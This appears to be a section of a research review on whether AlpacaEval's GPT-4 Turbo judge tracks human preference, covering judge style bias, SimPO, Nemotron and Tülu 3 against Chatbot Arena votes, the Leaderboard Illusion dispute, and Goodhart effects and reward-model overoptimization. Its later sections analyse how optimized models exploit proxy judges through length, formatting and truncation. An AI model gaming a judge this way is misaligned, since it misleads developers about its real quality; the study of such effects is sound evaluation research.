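All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. The scores differed a lot between judges. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5, nearly 13 points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave it. But it also scored the other three models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so self-preference probably explains only part of the difference.

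This is reassuring about large differences between well-known models. It provides little evidence about the rising scores on AlpacaEval, because all five models are proprietary and none was trained with the open preference-training recipe. The choice of judge can matter when methods are closely matched. SimPO's lead over tuned DPO nearly disappeared when Llama 3 70B was the judge.

One result in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests that labels from the judge's family don't always help. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with an AlpacaEval score of 12.2. They built preference pairs without a judge by always preferring an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B to one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the score to 36.1, compared with 32.8 for the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on GPT-4o's labels and on answers from much stronger models.

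They then had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs, and it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. The model trained on the new labels averaged almost the same over 11 tests, 62.9 compared with 63.4, but did worse on AlpacaEval. Its answers were about 200 characters longer, and the researchers think the length correction probably lowered its score.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the correction is meant to cancel the advantage of length, not to penalize length. GPT-4o's labels may have taught the model to write more instead of writing better, or the regression may have overcorrected. The paper tests neither possibility. A labeler from the judge's own family did not produce a higher score here. But the starting model had already learned from some GPT-4o answers, so GPT-4o still influenced the experiment even with the size rule.

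### Style and substance

An answer can suit the judge in length, layout and manner and still be wrong. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether higher scores from automatic judges correlate with more knowledge, better instruction-following and greater safety. They ran their judge experiments on Arena-Hard, not AlpacaEval, and caution against assuming that every judge-based test behaves the same way, though both of these tests usually use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

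They first compared the rankings of eight leading models on four public benchmarks. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known correct answers. Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.68 with those collections, so part of the gap reflects what people prefer rather than a fault of the judge. All of these figures are imprecise because they are based on only eight models.

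The researchers then changed the judge's instructions so that it rated five qualities of each answer as well as giving an overall verdict. Across models, and averaged over four judges, the ratings' correlations with the overall score were 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

Such a close match does not show that style determined the verdict, because the same judge produced every rating and may have given high style marks to answers it already preferred. Feuer and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering one high-scoring model's answers and measuring how much its score fell.

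| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A factual error lowered the judge's score much less than an unpleasant tone did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because each false answer differed from the original in one place, while the sarcastic answers differed throughout. A reader who didn't know the subject might also miss the error. Still, most people would prefer a rude correct answer to a polite false one, but the judge's scores imply the opposite preference. Researchers have also obtained top AlpacaEval scores with answers that contained no information.

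Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench, a benchmark of about 152,000 questions from 19 existing tests with known answers, to see what preference training does beyond the judge's score. They tested three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different instruction dataset, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
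| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two. Knowledge scores fell by one to two points in all three, a small drop but larger than the margin of error. Changes in instruction-following were all within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved in all three cases, by five points for the Magpie model, so DPO changed more than style. But the Arena-Hard scores alone suggested a far better model than the other tests did. Other loss functions did not remove the trade-off. ORPO did somewhat better than DPO, but no method improved on the fine-tuned model in every respect.

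DPO can also raise an AlpacaEval score when the training data contains only the first half of each answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the answers in a preference dataset this way and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them. With GPT-4o as the judge, the LC win rate rose from 21.5 to 25.2, compared with 24.9 after training on the full answers. Keeping only the first quarter removed the gain.

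Leaving out the second half of the answers made no measurable difference to the score, even though that half is often where a calculation reaches its result or an argument its conclusion. This does not mean that the model learned only style, because the opening of an answer contains substance as well as tone and layout. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened answers may improve the metrics while moving a model further from what people value.

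## What human votes showed

Visitors to Chatbot Arena also preferred SimPO's version of Gemma 2 9B to the original, but only slightly. SimPO training raised the model's length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval by 21 points. In the Arena, the model gained 24 points on an Elo-like scale, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against the original. There is a similar gap between the AlpacaEval judge's preferences and human votes for other open models.

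### Gemma 2 9B before and after SimPO

The Arena included AlpacaEval's baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so a win rate against it can be calculated from human votes too. The table combines Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval results with Arena scores from March 21, 2025.

| | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena score | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.1 | 38.1 | 1,192 | 57,205 |
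| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO | 72.4 | 65.9 | 1,216 | 10,553 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1,250 | 103,769 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 55.0 | 46.1 | 1,256 | 102,191 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5 | 29.1 | 1,247 | 202,722 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 33.2 | 1,206 | 163,698 |

The Elo formula turns the score differences into expected win rates against the baseline, before and after SimPO training:

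$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1250-1192)/400}} \approx 0.417 \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1250-1216)/400}} \approx 0.451$$

Voters would therefore choose Gemma's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's about 42% of the time before training and 45% after. Gemma's raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 38.1 before training, within four points of the voters' figure, and 65.9 after, 21 points above it. The LC win rate was nine points above the voters' figure before training and 27 points above it after.

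The same formula, applied in reverse, converts a rise in win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% against a fixed opponent into about 160 points on the Arena's scale. The actual rise was 24 points, or 15% of that.

The gain among voters is real, though. The Arena's 95% margins are about 3 points for the original model and 5 for the SimPO version, so the difference probably lies between 18 and 30 points. In September 2024 the SimPO version ranked 25th, up from the original's 36th, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In March 2025 it still had the highest score of any listed model known to be that small, four points ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

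In their conference slides, Meng and colleagues call the model "on-par" with Gemma 2 27B, which has three times as many parameters. The 27B model scored 1,220 in March 2025, so SimPO had closed 24 points of the 28-point gap between the two sizes. Few other ways of improving a model take as little compute as such a short training run, even if the improvement is much smaller than one would expect from AlpacaEval.

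### Ties, noise and different questions

The two scales don't have to match exactly, because Arena voters can declare a tie, which counts as half a win for each model and pulls the win rate toward 50. If voters tied 30% of the time and agreed with the judge otherwise, a win rate of 72.4 would become 65.7.

Careless votes have the same effect. But to shrink a gain of 21.3 points to 3.4, about 84% of votes would have to be random. No model could then win more than about 58% of its comparisons, yet the Arena's scores imply that the top model in March 2025, a preview of xAI's Grok 3, would beat the November version of GPT-4 Turbo 71% of the time.

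Ties and random votes also cannot change which of two models is ahead, so they could bring 72.4 closer to 50 but not down to 45. Nor can they explain the results against the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On AlpacaEval, SimPO's Gemma leads that model by 72.4 to 55.0, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies winning about 68% of direct comparisons. In the Arena, it trails by 40 points, which implies winning 44%. The margins of error are far too small to account for the difference.

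The models' order could reverse because the questions differ. AlpacaEval has many short general questions, while Arena visitors write their own prompts, including long technical requests, and can continue the conversation. A model with 9 billion parameters might match GPT-4 Turbo at explaining how the US states got their names but fall behind on a programming problem. Its AlpacaEval score would then be correct for AlpacaEval's questions but misleading about general use. Human votes on AlpacaEval's own instructions could test this explanation, but Arena scores that mix all kinds of prompts cannot.

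SimPO did not cause every reversal in the table. Before SimPO training, Gemma 2 9B already led Claude 3 Opus by more than ten points on the LC win rate, although it was 55 points behind in the Arena.

### Style control in the Arena

Voters reward length and formatting too, so a gain in votes can come partly from presentation. In August 2024 the Arena's operators introduced style control, a ranking that adjusts for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains how it works. Style control extends the Bradley–Terry model behind the ordinary ranking with terms for the differences in style between two answers:

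$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, and the four $z$ values describe length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For a feature $f$, each $z$ is a normalized version of

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

This makes the length difference relative. Before normalization, a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's correction uses the absolute gap. It also estimates a separate length effect for each model. The Arena estimates one effect from all votes together, so a model whose answers are all long is less of a problem.

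Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would therefore win about 56% of votes against an equally good one. Without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients were two to four times as large, presumably because long answers usually contain more formatting.

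The adjustment changed several models' rankings substantially. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok 2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If a model works through a reasoning problem step by step, its answer becomes both longer and more likely to be correct, and the regression may attribute some of the benefit of correctness to length.

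Most of SimPO's gain remained under style control. In March 2025, the SimPO version of Gemma ranked 66th overall, 16 places above the original at 82nd. With style control, it ranked 62nd, 14 places above the original at 76th. These gaps are rough, because the Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate, and a difference of a few points can move a model many places where the list is crowded.

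Style control also widens the disagreement with AlpacaEval. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 47th to 34th, and the November version from 53rd to 39th. Both were further ahead of SimPO's Gemma with style control than without it, so formatting differences cannot explain why voters preferred them.

### Nemotron and Tülu 3

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a model from NVIDIA, is a test of whether the gap also appears when people supply the preference labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected judgments from three to five annotators on most pairs of answers, with a written reason for each choice. They discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much or had no clear preference, which left 7,118. They trained a reward model on these pairs and on earlier human ratings, then used it to further train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

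Training used REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and each answer became more likely if its reward was above the average of the other three. The LC win rate rose from 38.1 to 57.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0. Both scores matched or exceeded those of GPT-4o (57.5 and 79.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (52.4 and 79.2). Answers to MT-Bench questions became 27% longer. Training with DPO on the same human preferences gave an LC win rate of only 40 to 41 and made answers shorter than the starting model's.

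Wang and colleagues take the high length-controlled score as a sign that the extra text was meaningful. But they caution that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may not be able to assess answers at their level. The researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo's MT-Bench grades as a validation measure to choose checkpoints, so the judge somewhat influenced the model.

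Nemotron scored 1,268 in the Arena, a good result for an open model. That was 20 points above its starting model, level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 17 points below the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Under style control, Nemotron drops from 33rd to 54th and its starting model from 54th to 59th, which cuts Nemotron's lead from 21 places to five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises to 20th.

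It is hard to say how much of Nemotron's gain was only style, as one of the paper's examples shows. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the model opened with "A sweet question!", put the letters in a numbered list and gave the total in bold. It was also the only model in the comparison to answer correctly. The list made the answer longer and more heavily formatted, but it probably also helped the model count.

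*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully open recipe that starts from Meta's raw Llama 3.1 models and combines imitation of good answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Meta's Instruct models start from the same raw models, so the comparison is between two complete recipes rather than between one model before and after training.

The table compares LC win rates with Arena scores for all four pairs of models. It converts each pair of win rates and each pair of scores into an expected head-to-head result.

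| | LC win rates | Expected win rate from AlpacaEval | Expected win rate from Arena scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO against Gemma 2 9B | 72.4 and 51.1 | 72% | 53% |
| Nemotron 70B against Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 57.6 and 38.1 | 69% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 34.5 and 24.2 | 62% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B against Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 49.8 and 33.4 | 66% | 49% |

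Tülu 3 8B scored 1,186 in the Arena and its Llama counterpart scored 1,176, a lead about as large as the margin of error. Tülu 3 70B scored 1,244 and its counterpart scored 1,248, which is a tie given the roughly 3,000 votes on the Tülu model. The conversion from AlpacaEval is approximate, partly because different groups report different scores for the same model. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, has an LC win rate of 38.1 in NVIDIA's paper and 33.4 in the Tülu paper. That five-point difference is still too small to explain the gap between 66% and 49%.

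The Tülu researchers split their tests into a development set, which they consulted while making decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at until the end. AlpacaEval was in the development set. The unseen set included HREF, a new test of the same general skill, with prompts written by people and, for most task types, human-written answers that help the judge. The AlpacaEval order reversed on HREF, where Tülu 3 8B scored 32.7 against 38.5 for Llama, and the 70B version scored 42.3 against Llama's 45.6.

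Lambert and colleagues suggest that the two tests contain different kinds of instructions. HREF covers 11 task types, and the larger Tülu model won on five. Selecting a recipe partly by its AlpacaEval score could also have produced the reversal. HREF may also have favored Meta's models, because its judge was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct itself. The researchers had chosen that judge because it agreed with people most often. The full evaluation procedure agreed with human majorities 69.4% of the time, compared with 67% agreement between people.

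The Arena votes show almost no difference between the Tülu 3 and Meta recipes, so they don't fully support either AlpacaEval, which put Tülu 3 well ahead, or HREF, which put it behind. Tying with Meta was still an achievement for a fully open project. In November 2024, none of the Arena's top 50 models had publicly available post-training data, and four months later Tülu 3 70B shared 49th place.

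Direct votes between two versions of a model, on the same prompts, would be stronger evidence than differences between Arena scores. A study would need about 1,650 decided votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53.4%, the figure for SimPO's Gemma in the Arena, but 40 would be enough if the true rate were the 72% that AlpacaEval implies. The human evaluation of self-rewarding models used 50 instructions, so it was large enough to confirm a lead of the size AlpacaEval often suggests, but it would usually miss one as small as that seen in the Arena.

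### The correlation with the Arena in 2025

When the LC win rate was introduced in 2024, its rank correlation with the Arena was 0.98. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) repeated the comparison in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, using 23 models and the Arena rankings of April 18, 2025. They included IFEval, which needs no judge because a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit.

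The last column of the table is a further calculation from the paper's published scores, using only the 16 models that rank highest under style control.

| | Correlation with style-controlled ranking | Correlation with ordinary ranking | Style-controlled, top 16 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, LC win rate | 0.746 | 0.815 | 0.30 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.37 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.74 |
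| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.893 | 0.76 |

The length correction no longer helped. The LC win rate correlated slightly less than the raw win rate, even with a human ranking that also adjusts for length. With 23 models, a difference of 0.015 is too small to be meaningful, but the drop from 0.98 is too large to be chance, since a correlation of 0.746 in a sample of this size has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89.

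Liu and colleagues think the correlations fell because the models are stronger and therefore harder to rank. Their scores support this. Of the 23 models, the 16 ranked highest in the Arena all have higher LC win rates than the other seven, but within those 16, LC win rate is a poor guide to Arena rank. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the highest LC win rate, 57.0, but ranked 41st in the Arena. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 22nd and scored 39.2, while Gemma 2 9B ranked 74th and scored 44.9.

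The models in the 2024 test ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, because in many pairs one model is obviously better. Part of the decline therefore comes from the choice of models and would have happened even if nobody had tried to raise an AlpacaEval score.

A weak judge may also be a cause, since several of the 23 models are better than GPT-4 Turbo, but the questions probably matter more. Arena-Hard normally uses the same judge, and its correlation stayed above 0.9. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the Arena-Hard answers with a different prompt, the correlation was 0.911, hardly higher than before. Most strong models can answer AlpacaEval's simple instructions well, which leaves the judge to choose on manner and level of detail. Arena-Hard's prompts also come from Arena users, which helps it predict Arena votes.

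These results provide little evidence about whether hill-climbing by open researchers weakened the correlation. Only one of the 23 models, Tülu 2 70B with DPO, came from a fully open preference-training project, and it ranked near the bottom on both AlpacaEval and the Arena. The rest came from large companies, which may or may not have tuned their models to score well with automatic judges. Evidence about hill-climbing has to come from cases such as SimPO's Gemma, where the starting model is known.

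### Private testing and unequal access in the Arena

Companies also compete for places in the Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. They began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than competing models.

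Their main complaint is that the Arena let companies privately test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, as happens when researchers report the best of 16 training runs.

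To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena, which runs the Arena, responded in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two identical models' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It estimates that even 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would inflate a score by only about 11 points, and that the excess disappears as new votes arrive after release. It also writes that its rules on testing had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit several variants.

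LMArena and Singh and colleagues partly describe different situations. Models with about 3,000 votes have a standard error of roughly 5 points, and the best of 50 equally good models will on average appear 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points. LMArena's estimate therefore fits a company choosing among variants of equal quality. Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose scores differ more widely. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which cannot both follow from the same assumptions. LMArena objects that they chose the spread arbitrarily.

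If voters do prefer some variants to others, picking the best one is not a statistical error. LMArena considers this selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that only a few companies could do this, and that a company with many attempts can outrank one with better models but only one attempt.

They also found large differences in access to data. Companies with proprietary models received 61.4% of all Arena data, including about 20% each for OpenAI and Google. Another 29.7% went to models with downloadable weights and 8.9% to fully open ones. LMArena disputes a similar figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9%, but most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

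When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge, not human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena prompts helps with similar prompts, but it does not measure the effect on an Arena score.

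These faults could affect the comparison between SimPO's Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI had far more Arena data than a university group. They matter less for the comparison with the original Gemma, because SimPO training started from Google's finished model and so inherited whatever Google had learned from Arena users. Selecting the best of several variants is also unlikely to have raised the score much. With 10,553 votes the standard error is about 2.5 points, so even the best of 50 equally good variants would gain less than 6. Singh and colleagues also found no private tests by academic groups in the months they monitored.

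Models also leave the Arena without notice. The audit found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the official list of retired models included only 47. Scores for two models are harder to compare when the votes come from different times, opponents and kinds of prompts. The two Gemma versions received very different numbers of votes, so this problem could have raised or lowered the 24-point difference between them.

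A company can also tune a model for human voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's operators as saying that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. The operators added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules. They later defended private testing by saying that they publish only the released model's score. Willison objected that a company could still choose which of dozens of variants to release.

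In their reply to the audit, the operators promised to mark retired models. They also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, they would label the released model's score provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. The leaderboard policy that LMArena published in September 2025 limits the ranking to generally available models and records every change of method in a public log.

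## Which Goodhart effects the record shows, and which safeguards address them

The Gemma model trained with SimPO gained 21 points with AlpacaEval's judge but only about three with human voters. Several faults can cause such a gap, and they need different remedies. For example, a larger set of instructions reduces sampling noise but does not correct a judge's bias toward bold text.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

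In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimization causes in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. On AlpacaEval, the proxy is the win rate and the goal is answers that people find more useful.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measured score $M$ is true quality $G$ plus a random error $Z$, the model with the highest score was probably lucky as well as good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when both parts follow a normal distribution:

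$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \big(m - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

Picking the best of 16 training runs by AlpacaEval score is a clear case of regressional Goodhart. If the sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the runs' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, only 24% of a run's lead over the average is real, so a 5-point lead reflects a true lead of 1.2 points. If the standard deviation of true quality is 5 points instead, 89% of the lead is real. The case doesn't fit this model perfectly, because the 16 runs share part of the error. The effect is fairly harmless, since the highest-scoring run is still the most likely to be the best, even though its score exaggerates its quality.

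Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Storm-7B without its length penalty is an example. Longer answers are often better within the usual range, but this model's answers were repetitive and far longer than that, and the judge still preferred them on average to GPT-4 Turbo's. The evidence is incomplete because nobody collected human ratings of those answers.

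In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy directly does not raise the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length can produce long answers that are no more informative. Singhal and colleagues came close to testing this when they rewarded length alone and got nearly the same win rates as with learned reward models. But the models they trained this way seem to have become more descriptive, so some of the extra text probably helped readers.

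Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent who exploits the metric for its own ends. The truncation attack on the length-controlled (LC) win rate fits the definition but is the weakest match of the four, because the test's own designers carried it out to find the flaw. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a milder case, the "cobra effect", named for a story that people in colonial India began breeding cobras after officials offered to pay for dead ones. A leaderboard that rewards win rates with recognition creates a similar incentive, even if everyone follows the rules.

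Goodhart effects differ in severity as well as mechanism. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimization of a metric is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. Most of the AlpacaEval record looks like the weak form or something milder, since the Gemma model trained with SimPO improved a little in Chatbot Arena. SimPO's released Llama 3 model, which lost about 20 points in school mathematics, comes closer to the strong form.

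### Labels, settings and publication

A judge's preferences can influence a model through its training labels, the choice of settings and checkpoints, and the choice of which methods get published. A rough calculation gives the most information each can carry. A preference label carries at most one bit, so the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback can carry up to 61,000 bits about GPT-4's preferences. Choosing one of 16 runs carries at most four bits, and choosing one of 100 competing methods carries fewer than seven. Detailed habits, such as which phrases to put in bold, are therefore much more likely to come from the labels.

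Even a few bits of selection can matter a great deal when the options are very different. For example, in choosing SimPO's learning rate on Llama 3, a group could pick the worse model for users with a single decision.

Labels also contain plain errors. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study poor answers that appear rarely in the data and win by chance. They prove that for a dataset of any size, there are cases in which DPO, IPO and SimPO all learn from such errors. In these cases, the trained model has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying close to the reference model does not prevent this. A good answer can also lose by chance, and training then removes it from a model that already preferred it.

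POWER-DL reduces the influence of untrustworthy preference pairs. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval, and its effect on school mathematics ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 7.1. In the same experiments, DPO and SimPO lost as much as 13.7 points in mathematics. The mathematics result is more convincing than the AlpacaEval gain, which was scored by the kind of judge whose reliability is in question.

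Selection by publication is the hardest effect to measure because methods that fail are rarely published. It becomes visible when researchers later tune every method with equal effort and the reported advantages over DPO shrink or disappear.

### Quality can fall while the score rises

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

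They express the amount of optimization as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The gold reward follows one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at a $d$ of 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. The gain falls back to zero at 16 nats. Snorkel AI's best-of-16 sampling reached 1.8 nats, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

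"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart comes from simple noise in the proxy, which cannot make the gold reward fall, so the decline needs another cause. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy.

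The same curve predicts a benefit from repeated training, provided that each round uses a new reward model trained on fresh labels. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so the model gains an extra $\beta d \log k$. Snorkel AI and the SPPO researchers used the same PairRM in every round, so their recipes did not meet this condition.

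How far it is safe to go also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

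where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more optimization no longer helps and may do harm. For 60,000 comparisons, about the size of UltraFeedback, that limit is at most 11 nats. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 10%. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments used no human labels and did not train the language model itself.

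*AlpacaFarm* gradually increased the optimization in three methods (PPO, best-of-$n$ sampling, and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its best-of-$n$ answers). It ran the experiment with three sources of preferences, including people, and each source supplied both the training labels and the final judgments.

| Source of preferences | Average error of one label against a majority of three | Win rate as optimization increases |
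|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.35 | rises, then falls |
| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of training labels flipped | 0.43 | rises, then falls |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | shows no fall |

Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt matched human labels about as often as people agreed with each other, but they did not reveal the over-optimization. *AlpacaFarm* attributes this to consistency. Noisy human labels produce a flawed reward model, and optimization exploits the flaws. GPT-4's labels are consistent enough for a reward model to learn them well, and the resulting outputs then score well under the same GPT-4 prompt. Best-of-1,024 sampling also looked much better than PPO with GPT-4's labels, whereas PPO did better with human feedback.

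The usual open recipe resembles the GPT-4 row, since its training data contains GPT-4 labels and its judge is GPT-4 Turbo. A rising AlpacaEval score is therefore poor evidence that human preference for the model has not started to fall.

DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues' scaling study found the same rise and fall in quality. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best a quarter of the way through the data and then got worse. IPO and the largest model were the least affected. The curve Gao and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well.

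They trace the problem to how little the data constrains the model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the dataset contains two votes, one for the first answer over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between those two answers' probabilities. A model that splits all its probability evenly between them has the same loss as one that gives each 5% and the remaining 90% to the third answer, which nobody rated.

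In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) reduced over-optimization by updating the reference model during training. In the Llama 3 8B Base set-up, the LC win rate rose from 18.2 with ordinary DPO to 27.7, and from 14.4 with ordinary IPO to 29.5. At the same distance from the starting model, answers also scored better on qualities such as coherence and correctness. Changing the reference model, as iterative training does, is therefore not harmful in itself, but the updates can be too aggressive. In a summarization test with a 2.8B model, the version with the fastest updates lost to ordinary DPO in 75% of comparisons.

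### Fitting the prompts or fitting the judge

A model can score too high because its developers fitted it to the 805 instructions or to the judge's preferences. A model fitted to the instructions does worse on others like them. If it was fitted to the judge, GPT-4 Turbo rates its answers highly on any instruction, but people rate them lower. A model may also have really improved, but only on simple requests. Three tests can distinguish these cases.

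| What the model has learned | Same judge, new prompts of the same kind | People as judges, same 805 prompts | Same judge, harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 805 prompts | gain shrinks | gain remains | gain shrinks |
| The judge's taste | gain remains | gain shrinks | gain remains |
| Simple requests | gain remains | gain remains | gain shrinks |
| Better answers in general | gain remains | gain remains | gain remains |

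Chatbot Arena differs from AlpacaEval in both its prompts and its judge, so it can show that a gain on AlpacaEval is too large but not why.

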